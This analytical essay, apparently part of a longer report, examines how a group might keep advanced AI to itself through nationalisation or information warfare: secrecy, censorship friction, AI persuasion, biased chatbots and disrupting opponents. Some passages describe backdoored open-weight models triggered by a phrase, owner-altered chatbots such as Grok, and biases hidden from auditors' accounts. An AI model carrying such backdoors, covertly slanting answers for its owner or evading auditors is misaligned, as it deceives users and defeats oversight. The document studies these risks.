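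Supporters of a national project worry mostly about theft. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies, and that these companies value speed too much to protect themselves. They report that a researcher at one company took one of them aside during a visit and asked them to recommend nationalisation. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the original project used about 0.4% of American GDP. That share would be about $120 billion today, which the government could afford.

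Critics reply that a Manhattan Project for AI is not inevitable. Armies have made heavy use of electricity, aircraft and the internet, and governments paid for much of the research on aircraft and the internet, but governments didn't gather their countries' experts in a secret compound to develop these technologies. Governments may also act too late. If officials become alarmed only when AI can do AI research, several companies and countries may be able to build such AI within a year, so taking over one developer would achieve little.

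Aschenbrenner's defenders answer that AI, unlike electricity, has a bottleneck. Just as a bomb requires enriched uranium, a frontier model may require a $100 billion cluster of chips, which is large enough for a government to control. The disagreement then comes down to timing. If AI that replaces many office workers arrives several years before AI that can do research, governments will have a warning and enough time to take control of the large data centres. If one system does both, they may have only months. Progress in AI research so far doesn't show which is more likely.

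Such a project is also open to objections even if it is possible. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that China would see the compound from space and try to disable it, and they note that many of the best researchers are Chinese citizens. Belfield would prefer a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies, because he thinks more countries would accept it as legitimate and it would be less open to misuse. Several governments would then have to agree before anyone could use the AI against the public, which would protect the public if those governments don't all want the same thing.

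Events in 2026 make outright nationalisation look less necessary. The government got two leading models withdrawn by letter in June, and the Pentagon found another supplier when Anthropic refused its terms. A national project would still give officials the weights, the keys and the staff in one place, with no private owner able to refuse a request or sue. The staff could refuse as long as the work needed them, but AI that could do the research itself would remove that obstacle too. Harris and Harris, who want the government closely involved, accept that the usual checks and balances were not designed for this. They propose a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use the AI unchecked.

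## Information warfare as a means of keeping AI exclusive

Instead of seizing computers, a group that wanted to keep advanced AI to itself could try to control what other people know and believe about it. Soldiers in a data centre are hard to hide, and a court may order them to leave. Controlling information would take far fewer people than searching every home with a good graphics card, and the group might never have to give an order that anyone could challenge in court. But it would have to keep up the effort for as long as it wanted exclusive access, because people don't unlearn what they have found out.

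### What counts as information warfare

Military writers have argued about the term "information warfare" for over thirty years. In *What Is Information Warfare?*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Libicki (1995) found seven activities that went by that name: attacks on an enemy's command posts and communications, battlefield intelligence, jamming and codebreaking, psychological warfare, hacking, economic measures such as cutting a country off from data, and a "grab bag of futuristic scenarios". He thought they had little in common except that one side tries to deny or distort information and the other tries to protect it.

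American officials have since become wary of the term "information warfare". The Joint Chiefs of Staff dropped it from *JP 3-13*, a manual for all the armed services, in 2006, and the US government has no official definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The Army calls its own work "information advantage" and uses "information warfare" for what adversaries do, according to DefenseScoop's *Army releases first doctrinal publication focused on information* (2023). The U.S. Army's *ADP 3-13* (2023) uses the term for an enemy's coordinated use of methods such as hacking, psychological warfare and influence operations, partly to control access to information. An elite that did this at home would presumably call it security or public education, so outsiders would have to judge it by its methods.

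Ordinary trade secrecy differs from information warfare because it leaves outsiders free to find things out for themselves. A company can lock up its training methods and make staff sign confidentiality agreements, but American trade-secret law lets a competitor use a secret method that it has discovered independently. Secrecy becomes information warfare when the company also interferes with what others learn or believe, for example by publishing false test results or paying people to spread doubts about a competitor's model.

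Libicki also distinguished information superiority from information supremacy. One side can easily have superiority, meaning better information than the other, but supremacy would mean stopping the other side from using its own. In his comparison, an army with more trucks doesn't prevent the enemy's trucks from getting through. Exclusive access to AI would require something close to supremacy, because the group would have to stop others from learning, which is much harder than knowing more than they do.

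### Hiding that a capability exists

People don't try to copy, steal or ban something they have never heard of. To hide a capability, a group would have to control the test results, everyone who has used the model, and any outside evaluators or officials who have seen it.

A group with a secret AI capability would also have to be careful about using it, because the more it benefited from the capability, the more evidence it would leave. During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read many German messages. When a message revealed where a supply convoy was, the British often sent an aircraft to "discover" it before they attacked, so that the Germans would think the aircraft had found it. A group with a secret hacking model would need a similar cover story for every break-in that its victims noticed, or it would have to use the model less.

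Hiding a capability also doesn't stop others from developing it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, worked out how two people could exchange encrypted messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but three researchers at MIT found the same method in 1977 and published it, so the agency had it to itself for only four years. Leading AI developers are usually much less than four years apart.

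How long a secret lasts depends on how many people know it. Suppose each insider has a one in a thousand chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others. With 3,000 insiders, the chance that the secret survives a year is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and the chance that it survives three months is about 47%. With 30 insiders, it has a 97% chance of surviving a year. A group that only needs a lead of a few months might therefore take the risk even with a large staff. If AI systems took over most of the research, as Forethought expects, far fewer people would need to know it.

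The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an assumption, and people have sometimes kept secrets much better. About 9,000 people worked for Bletchley Park at its peak, and the British public didn't learn what they had done until 1974. But patriotism and the threat of prosecution helped keep them quiet. One of them, John Cairncross, passed decrypted messages to the Soviet Union, so the secrecy worked much better against the public than against a rival state.

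### Staff who talk, and rivals who might

AI companies have had mixed success in keeping their staff quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI. Executives told the company's several hundred employees that April, and the employees kept it from the public until *The New York Times* reported it in July 2024.

The company had also made departing employees promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Vox exposed this in May 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, had refused to sign. OpenAI then dropped the threat. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns about risks without fear of retaliation. Confidentiality agreements can delay disclosure, but one person willing to give up a lot of money was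 enough to expose this one.

Companies were free to keep quiet about their in-house models until January 2026, when a California law, SB 53, somewhat limited this secrecy. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from the models they use internally, and they may not punish safety staff for reporting a serious danger to the authorities. But the summaries are confidential, and the law concerns disasters such as mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage, so it might not protect an employee who reported that the company was secretly using a model that excels at political strategy.

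Protests inside a company can stop it from doing something, but others may still do it. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract, and the Pentagon carried on with other suppliers.

A rival state may also discover the secret and publish it. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American and British governments released intelligence about Russia's plans. This made it hard for Russia to pass the invasion off as a response to Ukrainian aggression, although many people didn't believe the warnings and Russia invaded anyway. A state that uncovers a secret AI project could do the same, but it might prefer to protect its spies and steal the model. The Soviet Union learned about the British codebreaking from Cairncross and told nobody.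 Hostile governments also make false accusations, so an elite could dismiss a true one as propaganda.

### Making alternatives hard to find

Even if people know that good AI exists, a group could try to keep them from finding or running their own model. The group would need some control over search engines, download sites, app stores and the places where people exchange advice. The best evidence on how this might work comes from China's internet.

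*Censored* (Roberts, 2018) divides censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means punishing people for what they write or read. Friction means making information slower, more expensive or less convenient to get. Flooding means publishing so much other material that people don't notice what the censor wants to hide.

Censorship through fear has a drawback, because the censor must let people know what is forbidden. Roberts compared pairs of similar social media users who had written similar posts, one of which censors had deleted. The users whose posts were deleted were more likely to keep writing about the subject. In another experiment, people who saw a notice that an article was blocked tried harder to read about its topic. The Chinese government therefore mostly saves intimidation for journalists, activists and others with a large audience.

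Friction is less conspicuous. As Roberts told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, most internet users are impatient, so small differences in convenience have a big effect on what they read. Roberts found that on a typical day in 2014, 1.7% of Hong Kong's internet users posted on Twitter, compared with 0.2% in mainland China, where the site was blocked but could be reached with some effort. In a 2015 survey of Chinese city dwellers, 60% had used the internet, and 52% of those knew that the government blocked sites and that there were ways around this. Only 5% of everyone surveyed had ever got around the blocks, or about one in six of those who knew it was possible. The rest of that group mostly said that it was inconvenient, that they didn't know how, or that they had no reason to, and few mentioned fear.

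A group could use all three methods against open-weight models. It could prosecute a few well-known people who publish them, have the main sites remove the files and instructions, and release hundreds of broken or mediocre models with similar names. Offering the public a convenient free chatbot would also help, since most people who have one won't spend a weekend setting up a worse model.

Friction-based censorship fails when people suddenly want something badly. According to Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, downloads of tools for getting around the blocks rose sharply after the Chinese government blocked Instagram in September 2014 and after the chemical explosion in Tianjin in 2015. Many of the Instagram users only wanted their pictures back, but once they had the tools they went on to read banned political sites. A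 group that wanted people to forget about alternatives would therefore do much better to let rising memory prices exclude them gradually than to switch off a popular model overnight, as the US government did in June 2026.

Each reader of a blocked newspaper has to get past the censor, but AI models give the public an advantage, because one person who obtains a good model and the hardware can run it for hundreds of others, who don't need any technical skill. The censor would then have to find these unofficial services, which are easier to find than private users because they need customers.

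### When people don't want what they are missing

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when people get free access to censored information, using university students in Beijing from 2015 to 2017. Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views* gives the number of students as 1,800, while Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* gives 1,400. Chen and Yang randomly assigned students either to keep the censored internet or to receive a free tool for getting around the blocks. They also temporarily encouraged some of those with the tool to read foreign news, partly by offering prizes for answering quiz questions about it. They followed all the students for 18 months.

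Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students who got only the tool never used it, and almost none of the others read foreign news. The encouraged students did read it, and kept doing so after the encouragement ended. Lantern, an online digest of censorship research, puts the lasting difference at only 3.4 minutes a week on the main foreign news sites. But 23% of the students who newly discovered these sites later paid $4.50 a month to keep their access. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan to leave the country. Lantern reports that the median student moved from the 47th to the 56th percentile on a combined measure of knowledge and attitudes.

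The students passed on only a little of what they learned. Lantern reports that when a student read about a censored event, their roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. If everyone had three friends as close as a roommate and nobody's friends overlapped, each reader would inform an average of 0.38 others, each of whom would inform another 0.38, and the news would stop after reaching about 0.6 extra people per reader. Each person would need about eight such friends for the news to keep spreading by itself. Chen and Yang concluded from a similar but more careful calculation that Chinese censorship could probably survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access.

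People can therefore lack something important because they see no reason to look for it. The American Economic Association quotes Yang as advising that "we need to tell people where to look." Low demand might exclude people from AI in the same way. Someone who is happy with a company's chatbot and has never lost access to it has little interest in a free model that nobody can monitor or switch off.

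The comparison has limits because a better AI model, unlike foreign news, helps a student pass an exam or finish a job, and people who notice that competitors have one will want it too. Low demand seems most likely to keep people from the advantages they don't miss until a crisis, such as privacy and independence from the supplier, and by then the download sites might be gone.

### Cutting off a country, or selling it a fake

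Libicki discussed an information blockade, in which one country cuts another off from electronic data. He thought it would achieve little by itself, because people could still carry large databases across the border on CD-ROMs. But he thought countries might come to depend on expert advice delivered over the network by "carbon-based and silicon-based consultants", and that a blockade could badly disrupt such services. Hosted models are much like his silicon-based consultants, and an owner can cut off a country from them within hours. Open weights are more like the CD-ROMs, since people can copy them and carry them across a border.

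A quieter method is to give people an alternative that doesn't work as they think. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The agencies weakened many of the machines so they could read customers' messages. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, who later spoke publicly about his suspicions. American journalists reported on the affair in 1995, but many governments kept buying. The CIA didn't sell its stake until 2018, and reporters proved the full story in 2020.

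An elite could similarly publish an open-weight model with a hidden weakness and let other people rely on it. The group would need a supplier that customers trusted and would have to keep the secret from most of the supplier's staff. Researchers might expose the weakness by examining the weights or comparing the model with others, but this would be hard if the model behaved badly only after a particular phrase. The Crypto AG case suggests that people may also ignore evidence of a weakness if changing suppliers is expensive.

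### Persuading the public

A group that can't hide good AI might still persuade the public to accept having less of it. It could argue that open models are too dangerous to allow, or that AI is mostly hype and not worth the trouble. The group would need wide reach and some credibility, and journalists, rival companies and anyone who has used a good model could contradict it.

AI may make this easier. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in rating minus the change after a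 neutral chat about something else.

The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent eight more hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
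|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human writing speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | about 13 to 14 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

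Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as little and as slowly as a person, the coached debaters did just as well.

Persuasive ability would be hard to monopolize, since any fast model can produce a lot of text. Experiments by Hackenburg and others, published in *Science* in 2025, support this. They tested how well 19 models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. With such training, a small open-weight model could match the persuasiveness of GPT-4o, then a much stronger model. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less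 accurate, which gives opponents errors to point out.

In the *Science* experiments, tailoring arguments to the individual also added little to their persuasiveness. This conflicts with Robert Green's argument in *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that stolen personal data is what makes modern influence campaigns so precise and dangerous. Such data may still help a campaign decide whom to contact or threaten, but it doesn't seem to make the arguments much more persuasive.

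Unlike a campaign, the researchers also paid people to have the conversation. Suppose a campaign gets 2% of a population to chat with its AI, the chat moves them by 13 points, and 40% of the effect remains a month later, roughly what the *Science* experiments found. The average opinion then moves by 13 × 0.02 × 0.4 ≈ 0.1 points, and opponents with their own AI could cancel that shift.

The owner of a popular chatbot has a big advantage in persuasion because people already come to it with questions. If 30% of the population asked that chatbot about the subject and it argued equally hard, the same calculation would give 1.6 points. That might decide a close vote if it changed how people voted, but a lasting majority for giving up good AI would probably take much more. Controlling the model that most people use would therefore matter more for a monopoly on persuasion than having the best model.

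American law restricts attempts to influence the public more when they come from the armed forces than when they come from AI companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal law forbids the Defense Department from conducting domestic "publicity or propaganda", but doesn't define either term. Private companies have a free speech right to argue for their own political views, and no general law requires them to tell users about their chatbots' political leanings.

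### Chatbots altered for an owner or a state

Owners and governments have already altered what chatbots tell people. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions it gives the model before each conversation. In July users noticed from the reasoning displayed by a new version that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects.

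Users exposed both within days, but both were clumsy. A slight bias is harder to notice in everyday use, though researchers could find it by asking the same questions many times. They would need about 1,600 answers from before the change and 1,600 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot now favours one side in 55% of its answers instead of 50%. A university could easily collect that many, but the test works only if the researchers get the same answers as everyone else. A company could exempt known testers' accounts from the bias, or apply it only in one country before an election.

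China's government has openly required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023. When DeepSeek's hosted chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, it refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. But DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model, so the American company Perplexity retrained it to answer such questions and released the new version in February. Outsiders could not have retrained a model available only as a hosted service. Open weights therefore protect people against censored answers, provided someone corrects the model and others learn that the corrected version exists.

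### Honest warnings and self-serving ones

Someone who fears that a model is dangerous and someone who wants to keep it for themselves may recommend the same restriction, and one person may have both motives. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said in its technical report that it was withholding the model's size and training methods because of both competition and safety.

A company that profits from a ban on open models may still be right that a particular model would help people make biological weapons. So the first thing to check about a warning is the evidence of danger, and whether outsiders can test it. In the dispute over Fable 5, outsiders could test Anthropic's claim but not the Commerce Department's.

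Behaviour can reveal more about motives when it requires a sacrifice. Honest and self-serving advocates of a restriction will both give speeches about safety, so speeches are almost no evidence either way. Suppose, though, that 60% of honest advocates would let independent inspectors into their own laboratories, and only 20% of self-serving ones would. Someone who initially thought honesty and self-interest equally likely should, after seeing an advocate admit inspectors, think honesty three times as likely as self-interest. Other useful signs are whether advocates accept the restriction for themselves, whether they keep supporting it when a competitor benefits, and whether it covers only the dangerous abilities. A rule against AI helping people make nerve agents is easier to defend on safety grounds than a rule against all private copies of a model.

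It also matters whether the restriction ends when the reason for it does. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to write fake news. Critics called this a publicity stunt. That August two graduate students released a copy they had built themselves, and in November OpenAI published the full model, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI may have been too cautious, and the students' copy had made further secrecy largely pointless. But a company that wanted to keep the model for itself would hardly have published it. A group that wanted to keep a model exclusive for good would more likely find a new reason each time an old one failed.

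### Stopping opponents from organising

Even if many people know that a small group has far better AI and object to it, they can't do much unless they act together. To stop them from organizing, the group would need control over the networks where opponents talk, or good information about who their leaders are.

In a 2013 study, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts found that Chinese censors often left criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might bring people together for a protest or other joint action. Roberts adds that friction separates the few people who get around the blocks from the many who don't. Those few sceptics can read whatever they like, but they have trouble reaching the public they would need to have any influence, and being separated also makes them easier to watch.

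An elite could keep AI sceptics or hobbyists apart in a similar way. With thousands of agents, it could read every public discussion and place fake members in hostile groups to start quarrels or suggest bad plans. Members might eventually catch some of the fakes, but the resulting suspicion would do further damage.

Open attempts to silence people can backfire. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms. Four days later huge protests began, and police killed at least 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Young Nepalis were already angry about corruption, but the ban gave them a reason to act at the same moment.

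AI developers' own staff would be especially hard to stop from coordinating, because colleagues have each other's phone numbers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter over one weekend threatening to leave, and he was back within five days. But staff used their power here to defend a chief executive, so it wouldn't necessarily be a check on one who wanted exclusive access.

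### A substitute for seizure or a preparation for it

A group that already has the AI it wants to keep to itself can use information warfare instead of seizing computers. For example, a company with a secret in-house model only has to keep quiet about it and maintain a cover story. The secrecy might last for months if few people knew about the model and no rival had a similar one.

Information warfare can't replace seizure against people who already have a good open-weight model and know how to use it, but it could reduce their number and make seizure much less work. In the earlier example, searching ten million homes would keep a hundred thousand officers busy for about ten months. If friction and persuasion led 95% of the owners to give up their models, and the officers knew which homes were left, they could search those in about two weeks. But the remaining 5% would be the most determined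 owners and the best at hiding, and some of them would probably run models for those who had given theirs up.

Russia combined deception with attacks on communications when it seized Crimea in 2014. According to the U.S. Army, Russian forces cut fibre-optic cables, jammed telephones and radios, and attacked news websites. Soldiers without insignia then took the main government buildings. Ukrainian commanders couldn't tell what was happening or coordinate a response, and many of their troops surrendered. Vladimir Putin at first denied that the soldiers were Russian. In April, about seven weeks later, when Russia held the territory and no longer needed the lie, he admitted that Russian troops had been there.

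A group trying to take over data centres could use the same methods, with a blackout to delay lawyers, journalists and rival companies until its own people were in control. But Russia already had thousands of troops and a naval base in Crimea, so it did not rely on information warfare alone. The group would also struggle to predict whether its plan would work. In a Pentagon war game that Libicki watched in 1994, neither side knew how the other's information systems fitted together, so nobody could tell which of the proposed attacks would succeed.

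Information warfare at home would not give a government control over foreign developers. A government might convince its own citizens that Chinese models are useless or dangerous, but Chinese companies would still have them, and so would everyone in other countries who hadn't heard the argument or didn't believe it.
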